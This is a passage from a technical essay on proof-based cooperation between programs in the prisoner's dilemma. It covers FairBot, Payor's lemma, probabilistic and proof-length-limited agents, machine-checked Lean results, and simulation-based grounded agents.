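2. Suppose ⊢ x → y. By step 1, PA proves that x → y is in the completion. If x is in it too, so is y. Hence ⊢ P(x) ≤ P(y).
3. PA proves that the completion contains exactly one of x and ¬x. Hence ⊢ P(x) + P(¬x) = 1.

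Demski's fourth axiom also follows, since a complete and consistent set contains x ∨ y exactly when it contains x or y. All four axioms are therefore consistent if PA is, and PA can prove them for a function it can define.

Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022), in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, reach the same answer with a stronger system, RKf. Its P is a new symbol, and its axioms also require P to be right about every sentence of pure mathematics. To find such a P, they guess which sentences have probability 1, work out which sentences would be true if the guess were right, and take those as the next guess. As this repeats, some sentences eventually stay true, and a completion of the set of these sentences gives a P that satisfies the axioms. The liar sentence L alternates between true and false from one stage to the next, and the completion can include it or leave it out.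 Either way, P is wrong about L, but no rule of RKf requires a sentence with probability 1 to be true.

Consistency limits what the agents can know about their own credences. Cieśliński and colleagues show that adding the axiom "if P(x) = 1, then P(P(x) = 1) = 1" makes RKf inconsistent. So does adding an axiom that many philosophers regard as a law of rational belief: given that your credence in x is a, your credence in x should be a. Payor's lemma uses neither axiom, so the agents still provably cooperate with copies of themselves.

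### Cooperating with a known defector

Suppose A and B are threshold agents with a shared P, and the third member of the group is a DefectBot. A and B each cooperate exactly when □_c(□_c E → E) holds.

1. ⊢ ¬E, from DefectBot's code.
2. ⊢ P(¬E) = 1, by the first rule.
3. ⊢ P(E) = 0, since P(E) + P(¬E) = 1.
4. ⊢ □_c E → E, because the first half of the conditional is false.
5. ⊢ □_c(□_c E → E), by necessitation.
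6. ⊢ A and ⊢ B.

In the earlier three-player game, the DefectBot gets 5, while a threshold agent in its place would get 4, so three threshold agents are not a program equilibrium.

A is correctly certain that someone will defect. It still cooperates, because it only needs enough credence in the conditional "if A has a high credence in E, then E is true". A is certain that it does not have a high credence in E, so its credence in the conditional is 1, and raising the threshold makes no difference.

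The derivation doesn't need the full laws of probability. Since E is provably equivalent to ⊥, A's condition reduces to

⊢ A ↔ □_c ¬□_c ⊥.

So A cooperates with DefectBot exactly when it is confident that it doesn't believe 0 = 1. With c = 0.9 and ordinary probabilities, A defects only if it assigns at least a 10% probability to its own credence in 0 = 1 being above 90%. Demski's extra axiom, that refutable sentences have probability 0, rules out the absurd case where A believes every sentence. But it also lets the theory prove ¬□_c ⊥, which is enough for DefectBot to exploit A.

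For provability in PA, the corresponding sentence is □¬□⊥, meaning that PA proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem this is false if PA is consistent, so Critch's agents defect. PA neither proves nor refutes its own consistency, and the provability agents are safe because P(x) + P(¬x) = 1 fails for that sentence. Critch's agents lose this protection if one of them reasons in a stronger theory than the others, but a threshold agent loses it through its own beliefs alone.

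Kogure and Kurahashi (2022) point out in *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics* that Gödel's theorem can fail if the box lacks either full distributivity or internal necessitation. Their main example is Rosser's form of provability, in which x counts as provable if it has a proof and no proof of ¬x comes earlier in the list of all proofs. PA can prove that 0 = 1 is not provable in this sense, because it can prove that no proof of 0 = 1 comes before a particular proof of 0 ≠ 1.

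Kogure and Kurahashi show that some Rosser boxes obey necessitation and weak distributivity. With one of these boxes, Critch's agents would provably cooperate with each other, but they would also cooperate with DefectBot. These boxes involve no degrees of belief, so uncertainty as such can't be why the agents cooperate with DefectBot.

The table compares the four functions discussed so far, all of which provably obey the two rules. The last two columns give the group agent's action. For the Rosser box, P is 1 for sentences provable in Rosser's sense and 0 for the rest.

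| Sentences with probability 1 | Does P(x) + P(¬x) = 1? | With copies | With DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sentences | no | C | C |
| Those that PA proves | no | C | D |
| Those provable with a suitable Rosser box | no | C | C |
| Those in the completion of PA* | yes | C | C |

An agent whose credences satisfy the reflection principle is worse off still, because it cooperates with almost everyone. If P(E) is below c, the agent is certain of that, and therefore of the conditional □_c E → E. If P(E) is above c, so is the probability of the conditional, which is at least as probable as E. The test can fail only if P(E) is exactly c. The agent would therefore cooperate with an opponent that it thinks has a 95% chance of defecting, whether or not anyone can prove what the opponent will do.

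### Requiring some credence in cooperation

An obvious repair is to make the agent check that mutual cooperation is reasonably likely. It would cooperate exactly when

□_c(□_c E → E) and P(E) > d,

for some minimum d. Against DefectBot, P(E) is 0, so the agent now defects.

The added clause brings back the problem that Payor's condition had solved. If a group of these agents gives E a credence of 0, the second clause fails, everyone defects, and the credence is correct. A credence of 1 would also be correct. If d is at least c, the first clause is redundant, since any credence in E above d makes the conditional probable enough to satisfy it. The agent then cooperates exactly when P(E) > d, which is the simple threshold test. Lowering d to 0.01 makes the agents cooperate on much weaker evidence, but mutual defection with credence 0 is still self-consistent.

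The same choice arises for any test that depends only on credences in E, credences about those credences, and so on. Against a known DefectBot, the theory proves P(E) = 0. It can then settle every claim in the test that compares a credence in E with a threshold, then every claim about credences in those claims, and so on until it settles the test's result.

- If the result is C, the DefectBot exploits the agent.
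- If the result is D, imagine a group of copies that are certain E is false, certain that they are certain, and so on. Their test has the same result, so they all defect, and every one of these credences is correct.

The beliefs in the second case give every true claim of this kind probability 1 and every false one probability 0, so they satisfy all of Demski's axioms. The axioms therefore can't guarantee that the copies cooperate. A test on E alone can guarantee cooperation between copies or safety against a known DefectBot, but not both. Critch's agents avoid this trade-off because the argument would require PA to prove that E has no proof. PA would then also prove its own consistency, which it can't do.

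Suppose the agent also checks something other than E, by requiring a credence above c that its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot. This protects it from DefectBot, which fails the check, but not from every opponent. A copy of the agent passes, because the new agent provably cooperates with CooperateBot by Payor's lemma, and the lemma then shows that two copies cooperate. But an opponent that recognises CooperateBot's source code can cooperate with that one program and defect against every other. This opponent also passes the check, E is still refutable, and the agent gets 0.

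### The two-player agent as a liar sentence

The Payor agent tests a different conditional, whose first half is about its own action. With credences, its definition becomes A ↔ □_c(□_c A → B). Two copies still cooperate, because the proof for two Payor agents uses only necessitation and weak distributivity. Against DefectBot, B is provably false and the definition reduces to

⊢ A ↔ □_c ¬□_c A.

The agent cooperates exactly when it is confident that it doesn't believe it will cooperate. *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* defines betraying a player as defecting when that player's cooperation is known. If nobody believes that the agent will cooperate, DefectBot can't betray it. Cooperating is then safe by the agent's own standard, so it cooperates. But anyone who works this out will believe that the agent will cooperate.

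If the theory obeys Demski's axioms and is consistent, it can't prove either action.

1. Suppose ⊢ A. Then ⊢ □_c A, so the theory proves that ¬□_c A has probability 0. The test fails, which gives ⊢ ¬A.
2. Suppose ⊢ ¬A. Then ⊢ P(A) = 0, so ⊢ ¬□_c A, and ⊢ □_c ¬□_c A by necessitation. The test succeeds, which gives ⊢ A.

Both suppositions lead to a contradiction. With the completion of PA*, the agent's action depends on whether the procedure adds □_c A or its negation, which depends on the order in which the procedure lists the sentences.

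The reflection principle implies that P(A) is exactly c. If P(A) were below c, the agent would be certain of that, its test would succeed, and P(A) would have to be 1. If P(A) were above c, the agent would be certain of that too, its test would fail, and P(A) would have to be 0. By the same reasoning, the agent's credence in the conditional it tests is exactly c, since any higher value would make P(A) equal to 1 and any lower value would make it 0. The test requires a credence *above* c, so it fails and the agent defects.

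The same argument applies to any opponent. The agent cooperates if P(B) is above c and defects if P(B) is below c, so it acts like the simple threshold agent, much as the original Payor agent acts like FairBot. But two copies can't settle on mutual defection at credence 0, because the argument also shows that P always assigns at least c to such an agent's cooperation. The only other possibility is that both credences are exactly c, but a theory that proves the two rules also proves that both copies cooperate, which excludes this case.

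This agent's safety against DefectBot depends on a tie between its credence and the threshold c. If the designer wrote "at least c" instead of "above c", the agent would cooperate and get 0. A working program couldn't detect the tie, because no computable function is coherent over a theory like PA, as *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* points out. It would have to use approximations, such as those of a logical inductor. *Logical Induction* (2016) shows that a logical inductor's probabilities for a liar sentence with threshold p converge on p. If the two-player agent's credences behave similarly, they stay close to c, and small fluctuations determine whether it cooperates. If they are also well calibrated, an agent with a threshold of 0.9 would cooperate with DefectBot about 90% of the time, and raising the threshold to 0.99 as a precaution would increase that to about 99%.

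Even with exact credences, an opponent can exploit the agent by using Demski's sentence L as a program:

```
def LiarBot(opponent):
    if P("LiarBot(opponent) = C") < 1:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

By the reflection principle, P assigns probability 1 to LiarBot cooperating, so LiarBot defects. The simple threshold agent and the two-player agent therefore both cooperate and get a payoff of 0, whatever threshold below 1 they use. If FairBot's theory is sound, it cannot prove that LiarBot cooperates, so FairBot defects.

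## Versions with limited proof length

A FairBot that actually runs has to limit the length of the proofs it searches for. Let □_k x mean that PA has a proof of x with at most k symbols.

```
def FairBot_k(opponent):
    for each string s of at most k symbols:
        if s is a PA proof of "opponent(FairBot_k) = C":
            return C
    return D
```

FairBot_k always halts because it has only finitely many strings to check. If PA is sound, FairBot_k is unexploitable for every k. But it cooperates less when the limit is low, and it defects even against CooperateBot if k is smaller than the length of the shortest proof that CooperateBot cooperates. FairBot_k defects whenever it finds no proof within the limit, whereas another agent without time to find a proof could act on its credence that the opponent will cooperate.

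The limit also makes it possible to prove in PA that a search fails. If PA is consistent, it can't prove of any sentence that it has no proof at all. But if a sentence has no proof of at most k symbols, PA can prove this with a proof that goes through every string up to that length. Such a proof may be extremely long, since an alphabet of 100 symbols gives 100^k strings of length k. Several matches below depend on whether a shorter proof exists.

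### Löb's theorem with growing limits

We can't simply replace □ with □_n, for a fixed n, in Löb's theorem. PA proves □_n x → x for every sentence x. If x has a proof of at most n symbols, then PA proves x and therefore the conditional. If it doesn't, PA can prove ¬□_n x by checking every string of at most n symbols, and the conditional again follows. The hypothesis of the theorem would then hold even for 0 = 1.

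Critch avoids this by using a formula p(k), whose content can vary with the number k, and a limit f(k) that grows with k. The hypothesis is that a *single* proof establishes □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for all k. If p(k) is always 0 = 1 and f(k) = k, such a proof would establish that PA is consistent, so Gödel's theorem rules it out.

How fast f has to grow depends on what each step of Löb's proof costs in symbols:

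- **Applying a general theorem to a particular k** costs a constant plus about log k symbols, because the proof has to write out k. Critch assumes binary notation, so doubling k adds one digit.
- **Distributivity** costs a constant. A proof of x → y with a symbols and a proof of x with b symbols give a proof of y with a + b + c symbols.
- **Internal necessitation** costs more. If x has a proof of k symbols, then PA can prove that it does, but the second proof has to verify the first. Let e(k) be the number of symbols this takes. Critch expects e(k) to be roughly proportional to k in a well-designed proof system.

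The bounded theorem requires f(k) to grow faster than e(c log k) for every constant c. If

⊢ for all k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k),

then there is a number k̂ such that

⊢ for all k > k̂, p(k).

The proof follows Löb's original, except that the auxiliary sentence L(k) depends on k. This sentence is equivalent to □_g(k) L(k) → p(k), where g(k) grows faster than log k but slowly enough that e(g(k)) stays well below f(k).

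1. Suppose L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. PA can verify that proof in e(g(k)) symbols.
2. Combining both proofs with the definition of L(k) gives a proof of p(k), with about g(k) + e(g(k)) + log k symbols. For large k this is less than f(k), so p(k) is true by the hypothesis.
3. Lines 1 and 2 prove L(k) for every large k, in a single argument of fixed length.
4. Applying that argument to one particular k costs only about log k more symbols. For large k the total is less than g(k), so L(k) has a short enough proof, and p(k) follows.

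For two copies of FairBot_k, let p(k) be "both cooperate" and let f(k) = k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, both programs can find the proof they need and cooperate. This holds without adjustment for exact copies, because p(k) is then a single sentence about one program. Otherwise, the length limit needs a small allowance for extracting each program's proof from the proof of p(k). The theorem therefore implies that both programs cooperate for every k above k̂, but it doesn't say how large k̂ is.

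Critch also covers programs with different code and different limits. FairBot_m has difficulty with FairBot_n when n is enormous, because even naming the opponent takes log n symbols. He therefore lets each agent's limit grow with the length of the opponent's code. If e(k) is proportional to k, it is enough to add 7ℓ² symbols for an opponent of length ℓ, so an opponent of 1,000 symbols would add 7 million to the limit. Any two kinds of agent that cooperate when they find a proof within these limits will cooperate with each other, once both basic limits are large enough. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published a revised version of the work in 2019.

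### Agents that do worse with more time

Critch and colleagues simplified the theorem by assuming that e(k) is proportional to k, so that f only has to outgrow log k. They then applied it to the agent CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"). CUPOD searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent defects, and cooperates if it finds none.

With a limit of 10 symbols, CUPOD cooperates with DefectBot, because no proof about DefectBot fits into 10 symbols. With a limit of a billion, it finds a proof that DefectBot defects, so it defects too. Two copies of CUPOD also cooperate with each other when the limit is 10, because both searches fail. Surprisingly, once the limit k is large enough, the bounded theorem implies that both find a proof of mutual defection, as the unlimited versions do. Raising the limit therefore reduces their payoffs from 2 each to 1 each. The same change raises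 the payoffs of two FairBots from 1 each to 2 each.

The theorem still holds with some randomness. Suppose each agent searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. For large k, two such agents both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 0.9 when q = 0.95.

Checking strings in alphabetical order takes exponential time, but Critch and colleagues point out that the order doesn't affect the result. If the designers put the right proof first in the list, both FairBots finish in a fraction of a second. This works only against opponents whose designers have prepared a proof in advance. Against other opponents, the program needs a good method of finding proofs.

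### Payor's lemma with limits

Payor's lemma looks easier to adapt because its proof uses neither an auxiliary sentence nor internal necessitation. In the comments under his post on group cooperation, Critch sketched a version without detailed calculations. Suppose a short proof shows that x is equivalent to "there is a long proof that if x has a short proof, then x". Then x has a proof of medium length.

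With s for the short limit and l for the long one, the condition is x ↔ □_l(□_s x → x). We can follow the original proof and keep track of the lengths.

1. ⊢ □_s x → □_(s+c)(□_s x → x). Turning a proof of x into a proof of the conditional takes c more symbols.
2. ⊢ □_s x → x, provided that s + c is at most l.
3. Let m be the length of the proof of line 2. If m is at most l, then □_l(□_s x → x) is true, and so is x.
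4. PA can prove x by verifying the proof of line 2, which takes about e(m) symbols.

So this argument requires the outer limit to be larger than the inner one, but that can make the agents unsafe. An example is a Payor agent with limits, defined by A ↔ □_k(□_j A → B), playing against DefectBot. Since B is refutable, the agent is in effect searching for a proof that its own cooperation has no proof of at most j symbols. If k is large enough for a proof that checks every string of up to j symbols, the agent can't defect. If it did, its cooperation would have no proof, the check would confirm this, and the agent would have found the proof it was searching for and cooperated. So it cooperates with DefectBot and gets 0.

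Gödel's theorem protects the unlimited Payor agent from this, but PA can still prove that a sentence has no *short* proof. Making the inner limit larger than the outer one restores safety. Suppose the agent cooperates because it found a proof of □_j A → B with at most k symbols. PA can then prove that the agent cooperates by verifying that proof, which takes about e(k) symbols. If j is at least that large, □_j A is true, and B follows by soundness. Two such agents still cooperate when k is large, but showing this requires the bounded form of Löb's theorem, because line 2 of the short argument is no longer available.

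Payor's own suggestion, also in a comment, offers a way to have both. His agent searches for longer and longer proofs and adjusts the inner limit as it goes:

A ↔ there is an i ≤ k such that □_i(□_(i+C) A → B).

Payor reasons that if the agent finds a proof of i symbols that its opponent would cooperate back, then proving that the agent itself cooperates takes only a constant number C of extra steps. He claims that two of these agents cooperate if both their limits are large enough, and otherwise both defect. He also claims that such an agent can cooperate with a FairBot that has a proof length limit. He didn't give a full proof.

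The claim about large limits is plausible, because the short argument also applies here. If B has a proof of n symbols, A finds the proof it needs at about stage n, for any n up to nearly k. PA can prove this general fact about A in a constant plus about log k symbols. B therefore finds its own proof at an early stage i, when i + C is still far below A's limit, and cooperates. By the same argument, A also finds its proof early and cooperates.

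The constant C is harder to justify. Proving that A cooperates means verifying a proof of i symbols, which by Critch's estimate takes a multiple of i symbols. If the multiple is greater than 1, i + C is too small for large i, and the safety argument fails. We can repair the agent by replacing i + C with e(i) plus a small allowance for writing down the limits. The inner limit is then large enough for safety at every stage, and for large k the agents still find their proofs early enough to cooperate.

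Payor had a different reservation. The agent assumes that its opponent can prove that it cooperates, whatever the context in which the opponent considers the question. He thought a weaker assumption might allow more cooperation.

### Whether the Payor agent is still a FairBot

With no limit on proof length, Payor's condition is another formula for FairBot, as *Is there only one FairBot?* points out. With a limit, each direction of the equivalence changes the proof length. The repaired agent with limit k cooperates if B has a proof of at most about k − c symbols. Conversely, if the agent cooperates, then B has a proof, but it may be as long as k + e(e(k)) symbols plus a small allowance. The extra length comes from proving that A cooperates and then proving that this proof exists.

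The agent therefore lies between two FairBots, one with a slightly lower limit and one with a much higher limit. It may act differently from FairBot_k when the shortest proof of the opponent's cooperation has a length between those limits.

Payor's definition might allow agents to cooperate with lower proof-length limits, although nobody has calculated how much lower. Suppose the opponent is FairBot_n with a very large n, and k is large enough to analyze the opponent's code but too small for the bounded Löb argument. The Payor agent can prove directly from the code that, for any j up to n, FairBot_n cooperates if □_j A. The Payor agent then cooperates, FairBot_n verifies this and cooperates too, and each gets 2. In the same position, FairBot_k would find no proof, and both programs would defect.

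### How large the limit has to be

In September 2026, Levine posed an open problem about proof length in Löb's theorem. He asks how many symbols the shortest proof of x can require, given a proof of □x → x with k symbols. He wants a polynomial bound with explicit constants for one standard proof system. Such a bound would show what proof-length limit is enough for cooperation, rather than only that cooperation is possible. As a first step, he suggests tabulating the smallest limit at which two simple agents cooperate in a weak proof system.

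For FairBot_k, he asks solvers to establish the "internal domination" that Critch's theorem needs, and then to calculate k̂ using "the repaired cooperation argument". He doesn't explain what was repaired, but "internal domination" points to a gap in the theorem as Critch stated it in 2016. That version requires only that f grows fast enough, but PA must also be able to prove that it does.

Let f(k) be k, unless PA has a proof of 0 = 1 with at most k symbols, in which case f(k) is 0. If PA is consistent, f(k) is always k, so f grows fast enough for the theorem. But PA can prove that 0 = 1 never has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, because f(k) is 0 whenever a proof of at most k symbols exists. So PA proves □_f(k) ⊥ → ⊥ for all k, and the theorem as stated would give ⊢ ⊥. Two FairBots avoid this problem because their f is simply k, and PA can easily prove how fast that grows. Getting an explicit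 k̂ also requires a provable bound on e.

### Machine-checked results

Three projects in 2026 put proofs about these agents into Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. A library by A. M. Berns covers the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues, with unlimited proofs. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a conference paper, covers nine programs with limited proof searches and the 45 pairings between them. An automated system built on that library reproved 40 of the 45 results.

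The most detailed treatment of proof-length limits is the formalisation that Duclaux and colleagues published in November 2026. They fix a particular proof system, which extends PA with a symbol for each action, and count every symbol in a proof. Critch and colleagues had assumed that verifying a proof takes a number of symbols proportional to its length. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, which is enough for the bounded theorem because any power of log k eventually falls below k.

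The bound would be a poor guide to a practical limit, though. Even ignoring constants, k stays above (log k)^16 only once it passes about 3 × 10^32. This threshold is so high because the bound is generous, and the actual requirement may be far lower. The proof of internal necessitation with limits takes up about 96,000 of the 159,000 lines of Lean. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code, and Lean checked all of it.

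The library settles 69 of the 78 pairings between twelve programs, including each program against itself. The table gives some results for FairBot_k, with FairBot_k's action first. Opponents that search for proofs have the same limit k.

| Opponent | Outcome | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | D, D | every k |
| CooperateBot | C, C | all large k |
| FairBot_k | C, C | all large k |
| CUPOD | D, C | every k |
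| CupodTrollBot | D, C or C, C | open |

The result for CUPOD confirms a conjecture of Critch and colleagues. They had noticed that CUPOD is FairBot with C and D exchanged, which suggests that the two programs choose opposite actions against each other. But they couldn't rely on this symmetry, because exchanging C and D in the programs doesn't exchange them in the proof checker. Duclaux and colleagues built their proof system so that exchanging C and D turns any proof into another proof of the same length. Each program's search then succeeds exactly when the other's does, so one program cooperates and the other defects. Since FairBot_k is unexploitable, it defects and CUPOD cooperates.

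The formalisation also corrected an error. Critch and colleagues had defined an agent that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection. They set its match against CooperateBot as an easy exercise and gave mutual cooperation as the answer, but the agent defects against every program when k is large. A proof that the agent defects would show that the premise "I cooperate" is false and the conditional therefore true, so the agent would defect. The bounded theorem implies that such a proof exists.

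### Proving that a search has failed

CupodTrollBot, from the last row of the table, defects if it can prove that its opponent's code is CUPOD's, and otherwise cooperates. It finds no such proof against FairBot_k, so it cooperates. FairBot_k cooperates only if it can prove in at most k symbols that CupodTrollBot cooperates, which means proving that another search with the same limit k has failed.

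Such a proof doesn't always fit within the length limit. Suppose a program searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, and the proof's conclusion would be false. So if the proof system is sound, the program finds no proof and defects, and any proof that it defects must be longer than k symbols.

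If FairBot_k could find its proof about CupodTrollBot, then the system could prove, in about k symbols, that no contradiction has a proof of about k symbols or fewer. For any particular n, the system can prove that no contradiction has a proof of n symbols or fewer. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that proving this takes at least n^ε symbols, for some ε above 0, but it is not known whether about n symbols are enough. All nine unsettled pairings depend on questions of this kind.

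FairBot_k is in four of the nine. The other five involve CIMCIC, an agent that searches for a proof of A → B with at most k symbols. With unlimited proof length, CIMCIC is also equivalent to FairBot. With limited proof length, the outcome of its match against CUPOD is still an open problem, while the outcome of FairBot_k's match against CUPOD is settled. This is further evidence that agents that are equivalent with unlimited proof length are not necessarily equivalent when it is limited.

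The same difficulty affects PrudentBot, which has to prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Duclaux and colleagues define a version that uses the limit k for both of its searches. It defects against CooperateBot for large k, but it is an open question whether it cooperates with FairBot_k or even with a copy of itself.

A much larger limit K for the second search would solve this in principle. K must be large enough to fit a check of every string up to length k. If FairBot_k's search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates fails, the check proves this within K symbols. If the search succeeds, PA is inconsistent and can prove anything within K symbols. PA can therefore prove that PrudentBot's second search succeeds without first proving its own consistency, and the bounded theorem then gives mutual cooperation for large k. The larger limit replaces the stronger theory PA+1, but K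 grows exponentially with k.

### Running the opponent instead

A program can avoid proofs altogether by running its opponent and copying the result. Two programs that always do this never finish, but a small chance of cooperating outright is enough to stop the regress. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, studies an agent of this kind, the *ε-grounded FairBot*, which he had proposed in 2019:

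```
def GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        return C
    return opponent(GroundedFairBot)
```

When two copies meet, each runs the other, which runs the first again, and so on until one cooperates outright. Every earlier copy then returns C, so both players always cooperate. With ε = 0.1, each chain contains ten copies on average, and only about one in 200 has more than 50.

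DefectBot gets 3 from this agent with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.2. A designer does better by submitting a cooperative program, which gets 2. An opponent that cooperates with probability q averages 1.2 + 0.8q, so full cooperation is the best response. With these payoffs, this holds for any ε below one half. The agent isn't strictly unexploitable, since it cooperates with DefectBot with probability 0.1 and averages 0.9 instead of 1.

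Critch and colleagues cite Oesterheld's argument that simulation takes less computation than proof search. They reply that proofs can be faster if the programs first try the hypotheses that would resolve the regress, as when two FairBots start with the right proof. The simulating agent works without being given that proof, but it must wait for its opponent's program to finish, including any proof search.

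Oesterheld proved that the grounded agent and a proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other. Let A mean that FairBot cooperates and B mean that the grounded agent cooperates.

1. ⊢ □B → A, by FairBot's definition.
2. ⊢ A → B. The grounded agent either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's cooperation.
3. ⊢ □B → B, from lines 1 and 2.
4. ⊢ B, by Löb's theorem, and so ⊢ A.

Oesterheld ignores limits on proof length, but the same implications hold for FairBot_k with □_k in place of □, so the bounded theorem gives mutual cooperation for large k. CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem here, because line 2 is the sentence it tries to prove.

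The original PrudentBot would defect against the grounded agent, because that agent sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld modifies PrudentBot to require only a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. With ε = 0.1, the modified PrudentBot cooperates with the grounded agent if θ is 0.9 or lower, and each gets 2. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects and gets 1.2 on average.
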